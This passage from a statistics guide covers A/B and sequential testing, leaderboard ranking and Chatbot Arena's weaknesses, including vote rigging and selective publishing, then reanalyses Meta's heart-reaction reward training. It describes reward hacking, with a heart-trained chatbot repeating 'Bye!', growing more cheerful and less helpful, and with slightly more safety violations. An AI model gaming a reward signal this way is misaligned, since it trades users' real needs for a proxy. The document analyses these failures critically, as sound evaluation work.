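The sample-size formula assumes one analysis at the end of the test, but dashboards show results every day, and teams want to stop when a result becomes significant. Even when the variants are identical, the measured difference fluctuates as users arrive, so each check is another chance to find it above the significance threshold. The table combines figures from *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017) and *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter.

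| Looks at a nominal 5% level | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited looks, the chance approaches 100%.

A team that wants only a few looks can use a stricter threshold at each one. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of looks, which is stricter than necessary because each look reuses the earlier data. For two looks, it requires a p-value (the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the variants are identical) below 2.5% at each. The Pocock correction allows 2.94% at both looks. The O'Brien–Fleming correction makes early stopping hard and keeps the last look close to an ordinary test. For three looks, it requires differences of 3.47, 2.45 and 2.00 standard errors. It suits a team that expects to run the full test but wants the option to stop early if the effect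 is very large.

With these corrections, the team must set the number and timing of looks in advance. With another approach, alpha spending, the team sets in advance only how much of the 5% false-positive rate it may use by each stage, so it can look on Tuesday instead of Monday. The team still can't use a nearly significant result on Monday as a reason to schedule an extra look.

### Tests that allow constant monitoring

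Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, developed p-values that remain correct however often a team looks and whenever it stops. They did this work for the testing company Optimizely, which put the method into its product. It works as follows:

1. Before the test, the team chooses τ, a typical size for the effects it expects.
2. As users arrive, the software updates the difference d between the arms and its squared standard error V.
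3. It compares how probable this difference would be with an effect, averaged over possible effect sizes, and with no effect. The ratio is Λ = √(V/(V + τ²)) × exp(τ²d²/(2V(V + τ²))).
4. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the largest Λ so far, or 1 if Λ has never been above 1.
5. The team may stop and declare a difference once Λ reaches 20, which makes the p-value 0.05.

The threshold of 20 comes from an argument about betting. If the variants are identical, Λ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game and still has one dollar on average, however long the game lasts. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20, because otherwise a gambler who stopped there would have more than one dollar on average. For rates, the formula relies on a large-sample approximation, so the team should wait for a reasonable number of users before the first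 look.

Suppose τ is 0.2 percentage points, the measured difference is 0.3 and its standard error is 0.1. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.003. Λ is 16, so the always-valid p-value is 0.06 and the test continues. After 56% more users, the standard error falls to 0.08. If the difference is still 0.3, Λ is about 159 and the always-valid p-value is 0.006.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true effect at every look simultaneously, while an ordinary 95% interval has that chance at one sample size fixed in advance. At the first look in this example, the ordinary interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points and the confidence sequence from −0.01 to 0.61.

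This flexibility sometimes makes a test longer. Johari and colleagues compared the lengths of sequential and fixed tests on data from over 40,000 experiments. The sequential test sometimes needed two to three times as many users when the fixed test's planner knew the effect size exactly. It was typically much shorter when the planner's guess was off by 30% to 50%, which is the more realistic case. The choice of τ matters less, since a value wrong by a factor of ten lengthened simulated tests by less than 5% on average.

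*Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) constructs intervals that are valid at every look from a chosen first one to a chosen last one. They are narrower than intervals that stay valid forever, and they are a good choice for most releases because the maximum length of the test is usually known. If a team starts looking after one week and stops by the end of the fourth, with users arriving steadily, one version of the method requires a difference of about 2.7 standard errors at any look.

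None of these methods corrects for repeated responses from the same user, so V has to be estimated with the delta method or the bootstrap. Outcomes that are still developing cause a similar problem, and the simplest solution is to count each user once, after a fixed period such as seven days.

A test that is validly stopped early also doesn't measure a variant's effect on days it hasn't covered. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) argues that when conditions change over time, the purpose of anytime-valid methods is to report honestly what is known so far, not to stop early and declare a winner. A gain on Monday and Tuesday may come from novelty or from weekday users. A sensible rule is to allow an early stop for harm on any day but complete the planned weeks before releasing a variant for its benefits.

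### Many metrics and many candidates

Testing many metrics raises the chance of a false positive, just as checking the results many times does. If a gain on any one of ten metrics would be enough to justify a release, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.5% for each to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%. It is better to choose one main metric in advance and use the others to help explain the result.

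A team testing many candidate models may accept a few mistakes as long as most of the winners it declares are real improvements. The false discovery rate is the expected share of declared winners that are no better than the old model. To keep it below 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of candidates, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. It then accepts every candidate up to the last one that passes.

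Suppose five candidates have p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, so it accepts only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the first three with 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and accepts all of them. Johari and colleagues show that a team that can stop whenever it likes needs always-valid p-values and a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg. With five candidates, that version divides the thresholds by about 2.3, so only the first passes.

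A team that produces a checkpoint every week may not know how many candidates it will test. *Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that never ends, in which the team adds candidates when they are ready and drops those that perform poorly. Each candidate has its own score, which grows like the gambler's money as evidence builds up, and a further procedure controls the false discovery rate across all candidates. The old model stays in the test as a control, and the team randomises users again whenever the set of candidates changes. The team may use any past result to decide what to add or drop. The guarantee assumes that users who arrive in different weeks come from the same population, which is doubtful for a fast-growing product.

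Even when the best candidate really is better, its measured gain is usually too large. If ten candidates are all identical to the old model and each estimate has a standard error of 1%, the best of them will appear to be about 1.5% better on average. Selecting only significant results has the same effect. If a model's true gain is 1% and the standard error is also 1%, the result is significant only when the measured gain is above 1.96%, and significant results show an average gain of 2.5%. In a test with 80% power, significant results overstate the gain by only about 13% on average.

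The best remedy is to test the winner again on new users and report only the second estimate. If there isn't time, the team can widen the confidence intervals. With two significant results out of 20, Johari and colleagues' method would use 99.5% intervals for those two instead of 95% ones. The wider intervals are more likely to contain the true effects, but the estimates at their centres are still too high.

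### Moving users to the better arm during a test

Adaptive allocation, like a bandit algorithm, sends more users to whichever variant is doing better, but this biases the averages. For example, two variants might each satisfy 50% of users. Each gets one user, and a third user goes to the variant with the higher score, or to a random one if they are tied. Each variant's measured satisfaction is then 44% on average. A variant with a lucky start gets another user, who tends to bring its average down, while a variant with an unlucky start keeps its low average.

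The bias shrinks as data accumulate, but it can be large for variants that the system abandons early. Ordinary tests also assume that the number of users in each arm doesn't depend on the results. Johari and colleagues proved that their test remains valid under adaptive allocation if the average rate of the two variants is known. It usually isn't, and they could not say how many false positives would result from using an estimate. Sandoval and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the allocation only between stages. A team that wants to adapt its allocation can do this too, log every user's assignment probability and use a method designed for adaptively collected data. For a simple choice between two checkpoints, a fixed split is easier to analyse, with less risk of mistakes.

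### Showing that a guardrail has not worsened

A guardrail passes only if its whole confidence interval lies within the limit the team has set. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and the margin is the distance from the current rate to the limit.

In the earlier example, 7% of responses draw a dissatisfied follow-up and the limit is 7.2%. If the new variant is truly no worse, an 80% chance of passing requires about 255,000 independent responses per arm, using the earlier formula with the margin of 0.2 points as δ. With 20 responses per user and a design effect of 2.9, that is about 37,000 users per arm. If the variant is 0.1 points worse, which is still acceptable, the distance to the limit halves and the test needs four times as many users. Guardrails with tight margins can therefore require a larger test than the main metric does.

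Even a very large test may fail to detect an increase in a rare harm. Suppose one user in 100,000 suffers a serious harm with the old model, and the new model doubles the rate. In a test with 100,000 users per arm, we would expect one case with the old model and two with the new one. There is a 14% chance of seeing no cases with the new model, and the chance of a significant difference is below 1%. Detecting the doubling 80% of the time would take about 2.4 million users per arm. If the company releases the new model to ten million people because the test found no significant harm, about 100 more of them will be harmed than with the old model.

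Even if nobody in the new arm is harmed, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about three in 100,000, or three times the old model's rate. The team should report that limit instead of writing "no harm detected". It can learn more by measuring a more common error that leads to the harm, such as wrong medication doses. Clinicians who judge both models' answers to the same few thousand medication prompts could detect a doubling that a live test would almost certainly miss.

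## How to rank models from side-by-side choices

A team with several candidate models can use side-by-side choices to find the ones users prefer before it spends weeks on an A/B test. The choices come from many pairs of models, so the team has to combine them into one score for each model.

### From pairs to a ranking

The Bradley–Terry formula can do this if each model gets a single score, θ, for all its responses:

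P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(θB − θA))

As when fitting a reward model, the software adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. At that point, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The team fixes one model's score at zero as a reference. The fit fails if some group of models has won every comparison with the rest, because the gap between the two groups' scores then grows without limit.

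Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in both cases. The formula multiplies them to get 2.25 to 1, so it predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

Users may then compare A and C directly, and A may win only 55% of the time instead of the predicted 69%. With 100 choices per pair, that gap is 1.8 standard errors and could be chance. With 1,000 per pair, it is 5.7 standard errors, and a single scale doesn't describe these models. Perhaps A is better at explaining and C at coding, and more of the A–C comparisons involved code. Software will still produce a ranking. With equal numbers of choices per pair, the fitted scores predict 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C, each five points off the observed rate. A team should therefore check predicted win rates against observed ones, and rely on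 the direct comparison when choosing between two particular models.

The formula has only two outcomes, so the team needs a rule for ties. The usual rule counts a tie as half a win for each model. With 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, that gives a win rate of 55%, while dropping the ties gives 57%. Either rule is acceptable if the team chooses it beforehand. Neither shows whether the tied responses were both good or both useless, so the team should report the two kinds of tie separately.

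### How many choices one pair needs

To detect a 52% win rate 80% of the time, a team needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 4,900

untied choices. If 30% of comparisons end in ties, that means 7,000 comparisons. If each user makes ten choices and the correlation between them is 0.1, the design effect of 1.9 raises the 4,900 to about 9,300.

This looks small compared with the 3.0 million responses per arm that a test needs to detect a 1% rise in thumbs up. Only one response in 20 got a thumbs up in that example, whereas every untied comparison gives a usable answer. Having the same person judge both responses to the same prompt also removes much of the noise.

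But the two figures measure different effects. A model could win 52% of comparisons because its answers are formatted more neatly, without solving any more problems. Only a test that assigns users to separate arms can show whether they tire of the model's tone after a few weeks.

### Chatbot Arena

The best-documented ranking of this kind comes from a public website. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site's first year. A visitor wrote a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then revealed the models' names. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models.

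The site showed closely matched models together more often, so the team weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was shown, to keep common pairings from dominating the fit. The team also calculated "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry formula is only an approximation.

To check the votes, graduate students re-judged 160 battles from each of two pairings, spending three to five minutes on each battle to check facts. They agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% of the time in one pairing and 90% in the other. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of battles, while the two students preferred it in 87% and 89%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement between students and voters to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.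 In the Llama-2-13B pairing, this made the better model's lead look smaller than it was.

The project has since become a company, now called Arena. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena limits repeats of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and discards conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its name. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

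A thousand votes gives only a rough estimate of a model's rating. On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a 100-point lead is a 64% win rate and a 10-point lead is 51.4%. A model with 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a 95% interval of about 22 points on either side. Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, giving the model's best and worst possible ranks. The best is one plus the number of models whose lower bound is above this model's upper bound. The worst is the number of models, including this one, whose upper bound is above this model's lower bound.

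A team choosing between two models should calculate an interval for the difference between their scores instead of checking whether their separate intervals overlap. In a 2025 example published with *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 was fourth, with a spread of ranks from second to ninth among the ten models listed. It had 1,079 points (interval 1,073 to 1,086), while a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was second with 1,098 (1,082 to 1,114). These intervals overlap, but the difference of 18.5 points is 2.1 times its standard error, if the two models' errors are independent.

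### Position, length and style

The formula can take extra terms for features that may influence a choice:

log-odds of choosing A = θA − θB + α × position + β × length difference + γ × formatting difference

Position is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. In the earlier example, where 55% of users with no real preference pick the left response, α is about 0.2. The term corrects for any left-right imbalance that remains after random placement.

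Arena found a less obvious bias in 2026, when it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. A model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added one term for this bias and another for users' preference for the left-hand response. A company that interrupts conversations to ask for a comparison should expect the same problem, because its current model will usually have written the earlier replies. It can add a similar term or run some comparisons on the first message only.

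Length and formatting are harder to deal with. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group then running the site, introduced "style control", which adjusts for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items (LMSYS, 2024). Arena reports that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

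People skim, and a long answer with bold headings looks thorough whether or not it is, so a company that trains on unadjusted choices may get a model that pads its answers. Adjusting for length and formatting can reduce this risk, but both are often useful. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and an answer may be longer because it includes a warning that the other one left out. The regression accounts for length but not the reason for it, so it also subtracts the value of the warning.

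Suppose a new model wins 55% of comparisons, a lead of 0.20 in log-odds, and its longer answers account for 0.15 of that lead. The adjusted lead is 0.05, or a 51% win rate. This is a prediction of how often users would choose the new model if both models wrote answers of equal length. It assumes that length has the same effect everywhere, which is not the case. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its search model leaderboard for style because style had different effects there.

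The team should report both figures and, if they lead to different decisions, run an experiment. The team can have one model write each answer in a plain and a formatted version with the same content, show each user one version at random, and measure whether users finish their tasks. If users pick the formatted version side by side but finish no more tasks with it, the adjusted figure is the better guide.

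### Private tests and unequal exposure

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which submits models to the site. The paper found that companies could test many unnamed variants and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

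The published model then tends to have an inflated score, as does any winner picked from several candidates. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a company exploits that noise when it publishes only the higher score. With intervals this wide, choosing the higher-scoring of two identical models gains about six points on average.

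The size of the advantage is also disputed. One part of the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another part reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and puts the gain at 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Arena's figure is about right for identical variants, since the best of 50 such scores would be roughly 14 points too high. The gain also shrinks as new votes arrive.

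A lead can also reflect a real difference between variants. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of 2.2 standard errors. If voters do prefer one of them, new votes won't remove its lead. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That depends on whether Arena's voters want the same things as the company's users.

Companies can also train on the prompts they receive. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data from Arena. Their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena prompts were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena points out that a language model judged the answers, so the result doesn't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. It is still good evidence that a model can get much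 better at one group of users' prompts without improving elsewhere.

Developers had unequal access to this data. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Its weighting can correct the scores for this uneven sampling, but small developers still receive fewer prompts.

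Weighting also can't make up for missing votes. The audit found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, B beat D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on another. When D was retired before the second kind became common, D's old losses stayed in the data and the final ranking of all four models changed. A company that compares this month's candidate with last month's scores runs the same risk, so the older model should stay in the comparison.

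Arena now lists retired models publicly and labels a score from private testing as preliminary until it collects enough new votes after the model's release. It hasn't adopted the paper's main recommendation, to publish every result. Under the 2026 policy, companies may still test several variants, and Arena shares those results with them privately.

### Fragile rankings and dishonest votes

A model's lead can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores.

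| Votes from | Removed to change the leader | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web pages) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

The top two models in Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4. Two votes decided their order, and both were losses by the second-placed version, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence on the fitted scores. For example, if a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss moves its score 19 times as far as a win.

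This is a worst case, since Huang and colleagues chose which votes to remove. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result shows that the top two models were practically tied, not that the whole ranking is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. MT-bench also has only six models, which may be further apart.

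Deliberate vote rigging could do more damage. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written with the help of the site's developers, estimated from simulations that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the leaderboard if the site had no defences. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran simulations on 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds could be enough. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, because software can often recognise a model from its writing. The site's developers knew of no real attempt when the first paper appeared.

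The site already used bot detection, voting rate limits and checks for suspicious users, and was adding logins. These measures make an attack harder but don't catch every attacker. In an early test of the site's method for detecting suspicious users, the stricter setting caught 13 of 25 users with meaningless or repetitive prompts and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record, which reduced the manipulation but didn't stop it. That filter has a serious drawback for a company testing new models, because it would also discard honest votes for a model that has improved.

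### Comparisons inside a product

Visitors to a public arena may be trying out models instead of doing their own work. *DSArena* (2026) describes how *Copilot Arena* (2025) moved the comparison into code editors, where programmers choose between two completions, so the prompts come from real projects. A company that does this can also check later whether the chosen code is still in the project, to find out how often the preferred response was the better one.

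Most of Arena's safeguards also work in a company's own product. The interface should show both responses at the same time, in random positions, and without model names or "new" labels.

Arena's published rules set no total limit on votes per person, but a company should set one. If ten enthusiasts make 300 choices each and 1,000 other users make two each, the ten supply 60% of the data. Counting at most 20 choices per person reduces their share to 9%. The company should also compute the intervals by resampling users, keeping all of each user's choices together.

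To check for fraud, the company can require a login and look for people who answer faster than anyone could read or who always choose the same side. It can also run an A/A test by entering one model twice under different labels.

The results page should show each candidate's win rate against the current model, with an uncertainty interval, next to the number of users and the share of ties. It should list every variant the team tested, including the ones it dropped.

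## Meta's test of models trained on heart reactions, worked through

Meta's study of heart reactions covers almost the whole procedure, from choosing a signal to testing the trained models on live users, and it gives enough figures for readers to check the main result. Han and colleagues worked on Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, where users can press and hold a message to leave a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but hearts met the team's criteria: there were enough of them, their meaning was clear, and they were linked with users coming back.

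### From hearts to a reward model

The team collected a million messages, each with up to ten turns of conversation history, and labelled them 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 otherwise. A random million would contain about 1,000 hearts, so the team raised the share of messages with hearts to 10%. If none of those 100,000 messages is repeated, they came from a pool of about 100 million. The team then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the label.

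Adding so many hearts inflates the predictions. It raises the odds of a heart from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111, so a predicted chance of 10% means a real chance of about 0.1%. What matters for training is which of two responses scores higher, and the inflation doesn't change that.

Han and colleagues report that, on later conversations, the reward model scored a message with a heart above a message without one 85% of the time. This test is easier than it sounds because the two messages usually come from different conversations. If one user has just written "thank you so much" and another has asked about a tax form, it is easy to guess who left the heart without reading either response. To be useful for training a policy, the reward model has to score better responses above worse ones when they answer the same prompt.

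The team tested whether a model can learn this from labels on separate conversations. They took Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful responses, kept one response at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on pairs. But the random choice made every kind of prompt equally likely to get a 1 or a 0, so the test left out the main difficulty with hearts, which are much more common in some kinds of conversation than in others.

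A missing heart is also weak evidence that the user disliked the response. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express the problem as

reaction = liked × acted

where each term is 0 or 1. Suppose users like 80% of factual answers but leave a heart on only one in 2,000 of those they like. They like 40% of companionship replies and leave a heart on one in 100 of those. The heart rates are then 0.04% and 0.4%, so the replies that users like half as often get ten times as many hearts.

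Comparing responses to the same prompt removes most of this bias, but a response can also change how likely the user is to react. For example, a warm goodbye can prompt a heart even if another reply would have been more useful. Wang and colleagues propose estimating the two terms separately. Their method is unbiased only if those estimates are correct. They tested it on simulated reactions, so how well it works on real hearts is unknown.

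The heart model also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped. The model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, too. The team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style, and relied on a separate reward model for safety.

### Training the three variants

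The team trained three variants of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses, a reward model selected the best, and training made that response more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The three reward models each had their own prompts: one scored helpfulness as annotators judged it, one scored safety on prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and one predicted heart reactions on prompts from real users.

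| Variant | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Heart weight | Hearts' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 23% |

Only the heart weight changed, so any real difference between the variants comes from it. But raising it also reduced helpfulness's share of the total weight, from 70% in the baseline to 54% in the aggressive variant. The aggressive variant could therefore become less helpful even if hearts and helpfulness never conflicted.

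Using separate prompts also meant that only the heart model scored the responses to its prompts, with no other reward model as a check, so a cheerful reply could score highly without helping the user.

### Ten points and a correlation of 0.95

The team also checked whether the heart model's scores predicted live users' behaviour. Ten earlier versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the team compared each version's average score with the change in the rate of heart reactions in its A/B test. The correlation was 0.95.

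With only ten points, that figure is uncertain. The standard method converts the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 1.83 here, with a standard error of 1/√(10 − 3), or 0.38. The 95% interval on this scale is 1.09 to 2.57, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.80 to 0.99.

Even a true correlation of 0.95 allows mistakes. If live changes in the rate of heart reactions had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across versions, predictions would typically be off by about 3 points. A version with a predicted gain of 2% would then have about a one-in-four chance of reducing the rate. Han and colleagues overstate the score's reliability when they write that checking it can prevent the release of any version that would do worse on hearts, though they also recommend separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

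A more serious limitation is that the team had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. A score can predict hearts well for such models but fail for a model trained to raise it, because training exploits the reward model's errors. In this study, the score still ranked the three variants correctly. It rose by 18% for the moderate variant and 33% for the aggressive one, while hearts from live users rose by 9.7% and 28%.

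Another Meta project had a clear failure of this kind. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On user prompts, their reward model rated the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any version. In the live test, a measure of how much active users engaged fell 2.9% (95% interval −5.6% to −0.2%).

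Nie and colleagues now recommend keeping this win rate below 65%. Their results don't support such a precise limit, because versions 11 and 14 had win rates of 66.5% and 68.1% and still raised the same engagement measure by 18.2% and 11.2%. On prompts from internal testing, the reward model gave version 12 a win rate of only 43.7%, which may have been a better warning, though one failure is not enough to establish a rule.

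### Recomputing the significance

In the live test of hearts, the software randomly assigned users to the three variants, and each arm covered at least a million prompts. Han and colleagues calculated significance using exactly a million prompts per arm and a baseline rate rounded to 0.1%. That gives 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate variant and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The variance of a count of rare, independent events is about equal to the count, so

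moderate: z = (1,097 − 1,000)/√(1,097 + 1,000) ≈ 2.12

aggressive: z = (1,280 − 1,000)/√(1,280 + 1,000) ≈ 5.86

The p-values are 0.034 and about four in a billion, which match the published ones.

The smaller result depends on the rounding. A baseline rate of 0.08% also rounds to 0.1% and would give a p-value of 0.058. With two million prompts per arm at the rounded rate, the p-value would be 0.003. The result also depends on how we correct for comparing two variants with the baseline. Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.025 for each, so the moderate variant fails. Holm's method, which controls the same error rate, applies 0.025 only to the smaller p-value and 0.05 to the other, so both variants pass.

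The bigger problem is that Meta randomised users, but the calculation treats prompts as independent. A design effect of only (2.12/1.96)², or about 1.17, would make the moderate variant's result non-significant. For the aggressive variant, the design effect would have to be about 9.

| Design effect | Moderate: 95% interval for the gain | p-value | Aggressive: 95% interval for the gain | p-value |
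|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 19% | 0.034 | 19% to 37% | below 0.001 |
| 1.17 | 0% to 19% | 0.050 | 18% to 38% | below 0.001 |
| 2 | −3% to 22% | 0.13 | 15% to 41% | below 0.001 |
| 5 | −10% to 30% | 0.34 | 7% to 49% | 0.009 |
| 9 | −17% to 37% | 0.48 | 0% to 56% | 0.051 |

The paper gives no data on how hearts cluster by user, so this is a sensitivity check rather than a corrected result. But a design effect of 1.17 would require very little clustering. For rare reactions like these, the design effect is roughly the average of the squared number of hearts per reacting user, divided by the average number. If nine in ten users who left hearts left one and the tenth left two, the design effect would be about 1.3/1.1, or 1.18. A design effect of 9 would require much more clustering, such as every reacting user leaving nine hearts, or one in 100 leaving 33 and the rest leaving one.

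The aggressive variant's higher heart rate is therefore very likely real. The moderate variant's gain is probably real too, since the three arms rank in order of heart weight, but its size could be anywhere from negligible to about 20%. Detecting a true gain of 9.7% in 80% of tests would take about 1.75 million independent prompts per arm, or 3.5 million with a design effect of 2. Nie and colleagues avoided the clustering problem in their own tests by calculating the variance from one total or average per user.

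### More hearts or fewer prompts?

The heart rate is the number of hearts divided by the number of prompts, so it can also rise if users send fewer prompts, which may happen when a variant ends conversations sooner. Suppose 1,000 users of the baseline send ten prompts each and leave ten hearts in total, a rate of 0.1%. If 1,000 users of another variant send an average of only 7.8 prompts each and also leave ten hearts in total, their rate is 0.128%, which is 28% higher.

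This concern is realistic because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the variants trained on hearts tended to end conversations. The paper doesn't report prompts or hearts per user, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from shorter conversations. Hearts per assigned user would have been a better main metric, with prompts per user reported beside it.

### What else changed

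Other measures show what the extra hearts cost:

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in heart rate | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The aggressive variant sometimes said goodbye at every turn. When one user typed gibberish, it answered "Bye!" and kept saying goodbye as the user typed more. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so the reward model had learned a real pattern. But that pattern reflects when users leave hearts, and a goodbye is useless in the middle of a conversation even if it fits at the end.

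Nie and colleagues found a reason why such a habit might reinforce itself. They hid all emojis from their reward model, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages. Similarly, a model that has already said goodbye may be more likely to say it again.

But the word "bye" accounts for very little of the gain in hearts. If messages containing it stayed twice as likely to get a heart, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% must have come from other changes. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Both variants trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Banning the word "bye" would remove the most visible change but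 leave these others in place.

Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. If the scores follow the standard formula, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response to the moderate variant's about 52% of the time, which is a small loss. The aggressive variant's gap of 0.25 raises that to about 56%, which is large enough to matter.

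Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in the moderate variant, a relative increase of 12%, and by almost as much in the aggressive one. The paper doesn't give the number of test prompts. A difference of 1.4 points would be about one standard error with 1,000 prompts and about three with 10,000. The summary's claim that training raised hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is therefore too generous.

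### Was the moderate weight a good balance?

Han and colleagues consider the moderate variant a healthy balance. It is clearly better than the aggressive variant, because it kept most of its helpfulness and didn't repeat goodbyes as the aggressive one did. The case for preferring it to the baseline is much weaker. Its gain in hearts is uncertain, while goodbyes nearly tripled, follow-up questions halved, and safety violations rose at least as much as they did with the aggressive variant.

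The expected benefit is also tiny, even if hearts cause people to stay. The team chose hearts because a 10-point increase in the percentage of responses with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, but the aggressive variant raised that percentage by just 0.028 points. That would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Among a million users with a 50% chance of staying, about 54 more would stay.

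That calculation doesn't rule out a larger effect, since a friendlier chatbot could keep users coming back even if they didn't leave more hearts, and a less useful one could drive them away. The study needed to measure return visits directly, but the published results of the A/B test cover only hearts. They show that Meta can train a model to get more hearts, but they don't show whether users were better off.

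Before releasing the moderate variant, a team should repeat the test with more users and count return visits, prompts per user and unresolved requests. Han and colleagues also suggest, as future work, changing the training so that the heart reward counts only when the helpfulness score is high. For example, the software could discard any of the four responses below a set helpfulness score, then pick the remaining one with the highest heart score. This would rule out useless goodbyes, however many hearts they might earn, but only if the helpfulness model gives them low scores.

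### Internal review and the users most affected

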